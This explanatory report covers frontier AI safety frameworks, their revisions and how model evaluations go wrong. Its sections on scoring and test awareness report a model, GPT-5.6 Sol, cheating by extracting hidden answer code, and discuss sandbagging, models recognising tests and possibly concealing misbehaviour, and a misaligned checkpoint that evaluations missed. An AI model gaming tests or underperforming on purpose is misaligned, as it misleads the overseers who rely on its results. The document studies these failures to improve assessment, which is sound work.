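Suppose the company in the hospital case releases its model on 18 January 2027. In June it sells an upgrade that lets the model work for longer and use more tools. On 13 September it learns of a near miss in which a criminal used the upgraded model to write working code to exploit a flaw in a real hospital's network. The hospital had fixed the flaw the day before he tried the code.

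| Date | Event | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Last day to approve the framework | AI Office receives an unredacted copy by 11 January |
| 18 January | Release | Full assessment complete; Model Report due at the AI Office |
| 2 June | Company approves an updated Model Report | AI Office receives it by 9 June |
| 7 June | Upgrade goes on sale | New full assessment and report must already be complete |
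| 13 September | Company learns of the near miss | Early framework assessment and new report if it undermines the case for safety |
| 11 October | Company's own deadline for both | It sends the AI Office the new report the same day |
| 18 October | Company approves a revised framework | AI Office receives it by 25 October; California requires publication by 17 November |
| 18 January 2028 | Twelve months after release | Yearly framework assessment |
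| 11 April 2028 | Six months after the last report | Next Model Report update |

The company may sell the upgrade on 7 June, but the report isn't due at the AI Office until two days later, so the AI Office can't count on reading it before customers start using the upgrade. At the first release, the company could have sent the full report as late as 8 February, but only if it had sent an interim report without delay and the AI Office considered the company to be acting in good faith.

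The company in the table chose the October dates itself, because the Code gives no fixed deadline for acting on a near miss. A company that doesn't set its own deadline may end up treating a wait until the next routine update as "reasonable". The Code is also somewhat unclear about whether an early framework assessment restarts the 12-month period, so the company keeps the January date.

If the attack had succeeded, the company would have had to report it by a fixed deadline, counted from the day it learned that its model was involved. The deadline would have been two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. The company would then have had to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

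### Reading a changelog

Because a company writes its own changelog, a reader should first compare the two versions of the framework, writing down what the company had to do before and what it has to do now, and then use the changelog to find the reasons. If the new version requires less, the reader can check whether the company argues that the old requirement did little to reduce risk or only that it was hard to meet. The date of the change also matters, since a company gains most from loosening a rule just before the rule would constrain it.

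Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, which makes it a useful example of how a framework is revised. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In the same update, Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late, which makes the longer interval look like a weakening. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, the effort made in a test to bring out a model's full ability. One good test can reveal more than two rushed ones, so the change may have been an improvement, but only if the later tests were better.

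In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard for dangerous models did not need to protect against sophisticated insiders. It explained that people seeking help with a biological weapon were more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it. This is an argument about risk, but the change is harder to judge because Anthropic made it in the same month it first put the standard into effect.

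Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed far more. Its changelog entry is only two sentences long and refers readers to a separate post. Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies item by item in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the table lists the main changes they found.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | No general promise to pause |
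| Security against theft by states | Required at a later capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that automate junior AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable | No such duty at this level |
| Radiological and nuclear risks | Covered | Removed without explanation |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | New category |
| Overall level of risk | No regular report | Risk report every three to six months |
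| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for future models | Public roadmap with non-binding goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now makes a narrower promise. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

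Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. It also concluded that it couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report it cited called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

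Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped while competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund report a further argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

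Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, objected that breaking the old pledge would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and that pausing to keep it would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They argued that a report calling the risk unacceptable will not have the same effect if the company carries on. They also criticised Anthropic for letting people think the pledge was firmer than it was, since a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They added that other companies might now weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return, and that Anthropic could have partly made up for the loss of the pledge with cheap, unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

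Even so, they ended up more positive than they began, because they preferred an honest policy to promises Anthropic wouldn't keep. That judgment depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If there was a real chance that it would, version 3.0 removed the policy's strongest protection. In either case, the new version requires Anthropic to do less about a dangerous model and disclose more.

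The disclosures have already given outsiders something to check. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its roadmap goals. One was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

A small revision can strengthen one commitment and weaken another. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, which it was already doing. It also stopped promising unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and now promises them to at least 200 employees. Its stated reason, that the company is growing and some of the material is very sensitive, is plausible. But the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, so having fewer readers weakens that check.

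The same version changed the threshold for automated AI research. A model no longer crosses it if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress steady. The change also affects when a risk report must have an outside review, because crossing the threshold is one of the conditions that make the review compulsory.

### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the April 2025 revision focuses more sharply on the most important risks and sets stronger requirements for reducing them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI added reports on how well its safeguards work. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. But OpenAI also dropped its promise not to release any model above "medium risk".

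OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, judging that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected this reasoning and pointed out that the first version had set a threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act. Dropping persuasion has less effect in Europe, where the Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories such as OpenAI must always assess.

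Google DeepMind expanded its safety framework in September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

All three companies have made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's safeguards can also become stricter because of competitors. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it.

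On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework again, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still assessing Astra, a model it thought might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had settled the question by showing that Astra, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

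OpenAI reassessed Astra when it had better evidence, gave it a higher rating and required stronger safeguards. But when a company rewrites its rules while applying them to a model, it should state which version governed the decision. Readers can also judge a change by the resources the company commits to it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That overhead is a better sign than new wording would be that OpenAI has really tightened its safeguards.

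Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a document for their legal duties, separate from their voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover California's law and the EU Code, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. A promise in the voluntary policy may not appear in the legal document. When a company deletes a promise, readers can check both documents to see whether it remains in the legal one, where a regulator may still be able to enforce it.

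## Finding and correcting faults in the assessment methods

A developer can retest its models on schedule and still misjudge them if the tests are faulty. Tests become too easy as models improve, tasks contain errors, and testers fail to bring out everything a model can do. The scoring rules may be unclear, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Even an accurate result may poorly predict what happens outside the test.

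The EU Code sets standards that apply to all of these faults. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Samwald and colleagues call a result internally valid if it is as accurate as science allows in the test setting, and externally valid if it is a good enough guide to the model's behaviour outside that setting. A result is reproducible if other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, and Appendix 3.3 covers tests of safeguards. A company must explain in its Model Report how it elicited and scored each evaluation. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so the AI Office can look for faults itself.

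### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, as would happen if every new model got through the copied hospital network. A saturated test still shows that a model can do at least this much, but it no longer helps rule out a risk. The Code requires a company to define at least one level of risk that its model hasn't reached, and the company will need a harder test to show that the model is still below that level.

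METR has run into this problem with its best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length means the time a human expert would need. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR gives each model about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula:

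*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half), and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve passes 50% at about 12 hours and 80% at a little over one hour. The 50% point therefore depends heavily on the longest tasks, of which METR has few.

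In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR (2026) soon reported that even the larger set was nearly saturated. On 8 May it added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A developer can estimate in advance when a test will become too easy to measure the best models. METR first published a horizon for Opus 4.6 on 20 February and corrected it to about 12 hours in March. Horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, starting from the corrected figure on 20 February, the best model would pass 16 hours in about eight weeks. METR added its warning after eleven weeks. Eight weeks is little time to write harder tasks, find people to attempt them and check the scoring, so this work has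 to start while models still fail much of the old test.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Open-ended tasks remain useful for longer as models improve, but people have to judge the answers, so results take longer to get and are harder to reproduce.

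### Faulty tasks

A task is faulty if the scoring rejects a correct answer, accepts a wrong one, or depends on something the instructions don't mention. One sign of a fault is that every strong model fails the task but solves harder ones. To check, an expert reads the failed attempts, and someone who hasn't seen the answer tries the task. The expert should also read some of the successful attempts, because a model that passes by using a loophole raises no suspicion.

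OpenAI found errors in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems with automated checks of whether a model has fixed the code. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. The bad checks lower a model's score and the leaked problems raise it, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

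The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI audited only the problems most likely to be faulty. About 82 problems were faulty, or at least 16% of the 500. That is still enough to hide real differences between the best models, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. In 2026 OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind. A developer that replaces a faulty benchmark should examine the replacement just as closely.

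On 12 June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI released a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 of the original 50 in the hardest tier. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on that tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so Epoch declared the tier saturated, about three months after correcting it. If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model scores below 100%, so a test can be saturated while the scores still seem to leave room for progress.

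### Two corrections to METR's time horizons

METR's January update, Time Horizon 1.1, also repaired faulty tasks. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. Most of the changed or removed tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that models could exploit. METR then retested 14 models with the new tasks and new testing software.

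| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When METR retested models on its new tasks, older models appeared weaker and newer ones stronger than before, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so part of this change probably comes from the choice of tasks. Without the retests, METR would have compared new models on the new tasks with old models on the old ones, and nobody could have separated progress from the change of test. A developer should therefore keep its old models available and rerun them whenever it changes a test.

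The second correction, on 3 March, was to the analysis. METR's software had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model fails mainly on the longest tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the strongest models' horizons came out too long. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR then looked for other weak points in the analysis. In one check, it changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were better than the real ones, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and pushing the 50% point towards longer tasks. Any developer can test its own scoring the same way, by deliberately improving the data and checking that the score doesn't get worse.

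The human times are also uncertain. METR measured them for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. But when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counted the people who had tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

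*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a different problem. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

For a risk assessment, the growth of the horizons is more reliable than any single value. If a developer required stronger safeguards at a horizon of exactly eight hours, a change in the analysis alone could move a model across that limit. The developer should set the limit low enough to allow for such shifts, and require a second kind of evidence near the limit.

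### Weak elicitation

If testers give a model poor tools, too little computing time or badly worded instructions, it will score below its real ability and look safer than it is. The usual sign is a score that jumps when someone changes the setup. METR saw moderate changes when it moved to new testing software. On the old tasks, the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference in their scores, and both did better with the old software, so using one standard setup can put some models at a disadvantage.

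To check for weak elicitation, testers can raise the computing budget in steps and plot the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the report should describe the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Testers should also read the failed attempts to see whether the model lacked the skill, refused the task or stopped because a tool broke. METR tries different setups on a small group of practice tasks, then runs the best one on a separate, larger group, so that it doesn't tune the setup to the tasks whose results it will report.

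Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and to give the model at least the tools it is likely to have in real use. In the hospital case, if a criminal could rent computers for a week and download free hacking software, a one-hour test without that software would not meet these requirements. The Code suggests adjusting computing time, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further for the task.

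Tests of safeguards can fail in the same way. If the hired attackers are unskilled or have only two days, a filter will appear stronger than it is. Appendix 3.3 therefore requires testing under adversarial pressure. It also calls for an assessment of how likely a safeguard's effectiveness is to change, since a new trick for getting past filters could invalidate last month's result.

### Ambiguous scoring and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

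Testers sometimes disagree about what counts as success because a model reached the goal in a way they hadn't planned for. METR (2026) faced this problem in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

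METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the results with these attempts left out and with them counted as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol would have failed without cheating |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol's other attempts show how it would have done |
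| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Sol would have succeeded without cheating |

None of these assumptions is safe. A model that takes a shortcut may or may not have been able to do the work. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The remaining results constrained the estimate so little that its upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

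A risk assessor therefore can't conclude that Sol has an 11-hour horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but the ranking depends on the scoring rule. The assessor also can't conclude that Sol can do work that takes a person seven weeks, because that assumes Sol could have properly completed every task on which it took a shortcut.

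The assessor may conclude that Sol cheats often when a test gives it the chance, which matters wherever nobody checks its work. The results can also settle some questions about ability. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for models with a horizon above four hours. All three estimates and both of the intervals METR gave are above that limit, so the model has very probably reached it. If the limit were 40 hours, one estimate would fall below it and two above. The company would then have to treat the limit as reached or find evidence that doesn't depend on how cheating is scored.

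METR also used scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and a trend is a poor guide to a model that departs from it.

Testers can prevent some of this trouble by writing the scoring rules before the test and stating clearly which methods are forbidden. METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. It uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review. When reviewers find a loophole, the best repair is to close it and run the task again. If there is no time for that, the report should give the result under every reasonable scoring rule.

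The right rule also depends on the risk. Suppose the model in the hospital case reaches the patient records by breaking into the testing software instead of the copied network. It has failed to follow instructions, but if the company is testing whether the model can break into computers, a score of zero would hide worrying evidence of that skill.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code counts sandbagging as deception and requires testers to minimise the risk of it.

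Models can become more aware during training that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. If bad behaviour declined over such a run, the developer couldn't tell how much of the decline came from real improvement and how much from the model getting better at spotting tests. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR in 2026, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

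The simplest way to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, then compare its behaviour in attempts with and without such remarks. But a model can recognise a test without writing so, and a low count of remarks is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't. Testers can also run the same task in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. If the model behaves well only in the artificial version, its good results in other tests are suspect.

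To check for sandbagging, testers can fine-tune the model on a few solved examples and test it again. A large jump in its score suggests that the model already had the skill and either withheld it or the first setup failed to bring it out. The company doesn't need to know which, because the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do. To make the model less likely to recognize a test, testers can remove giveaways such as made-up company names, empty inboxes and passwords in plain view.

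Training a model to stop mentioning tests would only hide the problem. METR gave OpenAI credit for not training Sol on its written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, as they might have learned to avoid detection. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less worried about today's models, and told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks for goals beyond those tasks.

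### Results that do not carry over to real use

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

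Developers' own records show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that the models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the trend predicted. Naam concludes that the well-known charts overstate what AI can do. That is a fair warning about forecasts of automated research, but a model that falls short of the charts can still be dangerous, because a criminal needs it to do only one harmful thing well.

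Tests on the copied hospital network could overstate or understate the risk. Staff at a real hospital might notice the attack, which makes the break-in harder, but a real criminal can take over when the model gets stuck and can try many hospitals, which makes it easier. Repeated attempts may help less than they seem to, though. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the model always fails at one kind of network, a hundred more attempts on it won't help, but the criminal can look for a hospital with a different kind.

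The Code suggests that companies record how the test environment differs from the real one. The company can then test the most important differences one at a time, for example by adding a defender who watches the network or by giving the model a human partner. After releasing the model, it can compare its predictions with monitoring data and incident reports. If criminals do something the company had judged impossible based on the test, the company should work out which difference caused the error before relying on the test again.

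### Giving the test a model with a known fault

A clean test result may mean that the model is safe or that the test cannot detect the danger. To tell which, a developer can run the test on a model known to be faulty, much as a laboratory checks a blood test on a sample known to contain the disease.

In 2026, Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations missed a severely misaligned checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training). These evaluations check for signs that a model has aims or habits its developer didn't intend. The miss shows that a clean result from the tests can't establish safety by itself, though one case doesn't show how often they fail.

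A test's miss rate strongly affects how much a clean result should lower the estimated risk. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is severely misaligned, and its test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it catches only half, the chance is still about 2.6%, five times as high.

To measure the miss rate, one team prepares several models with different hidden faults and mixes them with normal ones. A second team runs the usual tests without knowing which models are faulty. The mix includes normal models because a test that flags everything would catch every faulty one. Even if the tests catch all 20 faulty models in a trial, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

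The same method works for tests of ability. A developer can train a copy of its model to fail at hacking unless the prompt contains a password, then ask the testers to recover the skill without the password. If they can't, their methods would probably also miss a model that underperforms on purpose.

Faults that a team plants may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so a developer should keep any bad checkpoint that its tests missed. It can use the checkpoint to work out what the tests overlooked and improve them. It then needs other faulty models to check the improved tests, because a test adjusted to catch one model may catch no others.

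### Setting the safety margin from past errors

Since no method is free of error, the Code requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must allow for changes in the risk, weaknesses in the assessment and the possible failure of safeguards. The Code's examples include improvements in the model after the assessment, poor elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". It doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

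A company can measure the accuracy of its past forecasts only if it recorded them in a form that could turn out wrong. METR made such a forecast after testing GPT-5, predicting that small further improvements to such models were unlikely to create certain serious risks. When METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend, and judged the new model a low-risk improvement. The forecast held, though over a short period and for a model much like GPT-5.

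Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research did worse. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and that METR's own team did not expect a substantial speed-up. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in August 2026 it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the claim and estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for most of the increase.

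Anthropic may still have been right in August, because METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times and the speed may have risen after that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. But if METR's best estimate is right, even the top of Greenblatt's range was too low by 0.7. A company that expected errors of that size would start preparing its safeguards when its estimate reached 1.3 rather than 2.

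The company in the hospital case could set its margin from its own records. Suppose it recorded how many of the ten attack steps each of its last six models completed before release, and outsiders with better tools later got the same models to complete zero to two more steps. If the company's limit is all ten steps, it should treat a model that completes eight as having reached it.

The company should allow a margin of at least two steps. If the next error comes from the same pattern as the last six, there is up to a one-in-seven chance that it will be larger than any of them. The chance is higher if the new model differs a lot from the old ones or if attackers' tools are improving quickly. Where a mistake could kill many people, a one-in-seven chance is far too high, and the company should widen the margin or find a second, independent test. After repairing a test, it may narrow the margin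 only once new forecasts made with that test have turned out to be more accurate.

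## Choosing outside evaluators and keeping them independent

A second test is most useful when people outside the company run it, because they are less likely to repeat the company's mistakes. They must know the subject and be independent, meaning free to choose their methods, reach their own conclusions and report them without losing money or access or risking legal action. Developers usually pick their own evaluators, so anyone relying on the result should check the evaluators' expertise and independence.

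### Matching the evaluator to the question

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, distinguishes confirmatory from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the company ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they test the company's safety claims with their own methods. For the model in the hospital case, a confirmatory reviewer would read the records from the copied network, rerun some attacks and check the scoring. A robustness team would build a different network and see whether the model can break into that one too.

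Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk in question, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also have agreed to protect commercial secrets, if the company needs to share any.

A firm that has spent 20 years testing hospital security may have too little experience with AI models to meet the first requirement. Kalkar and colleagues would let it work with an AI evaluation group, as long as one organisation remains accountable for the result. The AI company could also test candidates by giving them a copy of its model with a hidden hacking skill and seeing which of them find the skill.

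None of these qualifications covers financial ties, so a consultancy that sells the company's products could meet all three. The company therefore has to check independence separately.

### The two exemptions in the EU Code

The company itself judges whether a model qualifies for the exemption for being "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must find that the new model scores no higher on good benchmarks for the risk in question, and must know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the danger.

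A company would struggle to use this exemption for a flagship model, because it advertises the model as more capable than the last. The exemption is easier to abuse for the smaller releases in between, where weak elicitation could make the new model look no more dangerous than the old one. Benchmarks also don't measure price. A model with the same scores at a tenth of the cost lets a criminal attack ten times as many hospitals for the same money.

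Small differences between models can also add up. Suppose outsiders test a company's first model, and each of the next five scores two points higher than the one before. If the company dismisses each rise as chance, the sixth model will score ten points above the only one that outsiders tested. The company can prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had an outside evaluation.

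The other exemption applies when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. But the company writes the call, and can write it so that nobody suitable applies. It could allow only ten days for the work, demand a security clearance that few evaluators hold, or publish the call just before Christmas. It also judges which applicants are qualified. A company that uses the exemption must allow for extra uncertainty, but the Code doesn't specify how much, so the company gives up little by using it.

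For a powerful new model, a company could abuse this exemption more easily than the other, though an investigator could often detect the abuse. The AI Office could ask when the call opened, what terms the company offered, who applied and why the company rejected each applicant.

Even an honest company may start too late. Suppose the company in the hospital case plans to release its model on 18 January 2027, keeps its call open for 20 business days and gives the evaluator another 20 to do the work. Allowing for Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year's Day, it would have to open the call by 18 November 2026, and that leaves no time to choose an evaluator or agree a contract. OpenAI took about nine weeks to do this. Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.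 If the company also needed nine weeks, it should have opened its call in mid-September.

While the EU was still drafting the Code, Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed a stricter rule in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a paper for the think tank Interface. Outside assessment would be the default, and a company would be exempt only if it could find no qualified assessor in a four-week search. That is as long as the Code's 20 business days, but the search would be a fixed condition, and "similarly safe" models would get no exemption. They also wanted the AI Office to set up an accreditation scheme for assessors, so that companies would have less say over who is qualified.

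They pointed out that the EU already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. It also requires yearly outside scrutiny of the largest online platforms, although that field was new too. They expected that a firm requirement would bring new evaluators into the market. But every cheap variant of a model would then need an outside assessment, which would take up evaluators' time when the strongest models need it most. The EU could keep the first exemption but tie it to the last model that outsiders tested. For the second, it could require a company to show that every accredited evaluator had turned down reasonable terms.

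### The shortage of evaluators

A company may fail to find an evaluator despite trying in good faith, because there are few of them. One evaluator, METR, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Its funding is growing quickly, though. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so comparing the two figures may overstate the growth in METR's yearly budget.

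Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how well models do the work of particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's minimum alone would average $200 million a year, almost 15 times what METR received in 2024.

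Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, which gives a rough idea of what a thorough assessment takes. If five developers each released two major models a year, and each model needed a team of that size for that long for each of four kinds of risk, the assessments would require about 80 people working full time. METR and Vals AI together have about that many employees, not all of whom test models.

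The number of evaluators also overstates how many could run and repeat a test without someone else's computers or permission. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes. In one joint test, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the records don't show that it ran any models. Among the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing, data, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent. The sample is small, and the researchers relied on published documents, so they may have missed undocumented arrangements.

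### Checking what ties an evaluator to the developer

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to check each tie separately.

| Tie | What to find out | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Who pays, when and on what conditions | The fee depends on the result |
| Selection | Who picked the evaluator and its team | The developer can reject team members without giving a reason |
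| Other business | What else the evaluator or its parent company does with the developer | This business is worth more than the evaluation |
| Shareholdings | Who holds shares or options in whom | Team members still own the developer's stock |
| Staff movement | Where team members used to work and may work next | They can join the developer straight afterwards |
| Future access | Who decides whether there will be another assessment | The developer can end access at any time |

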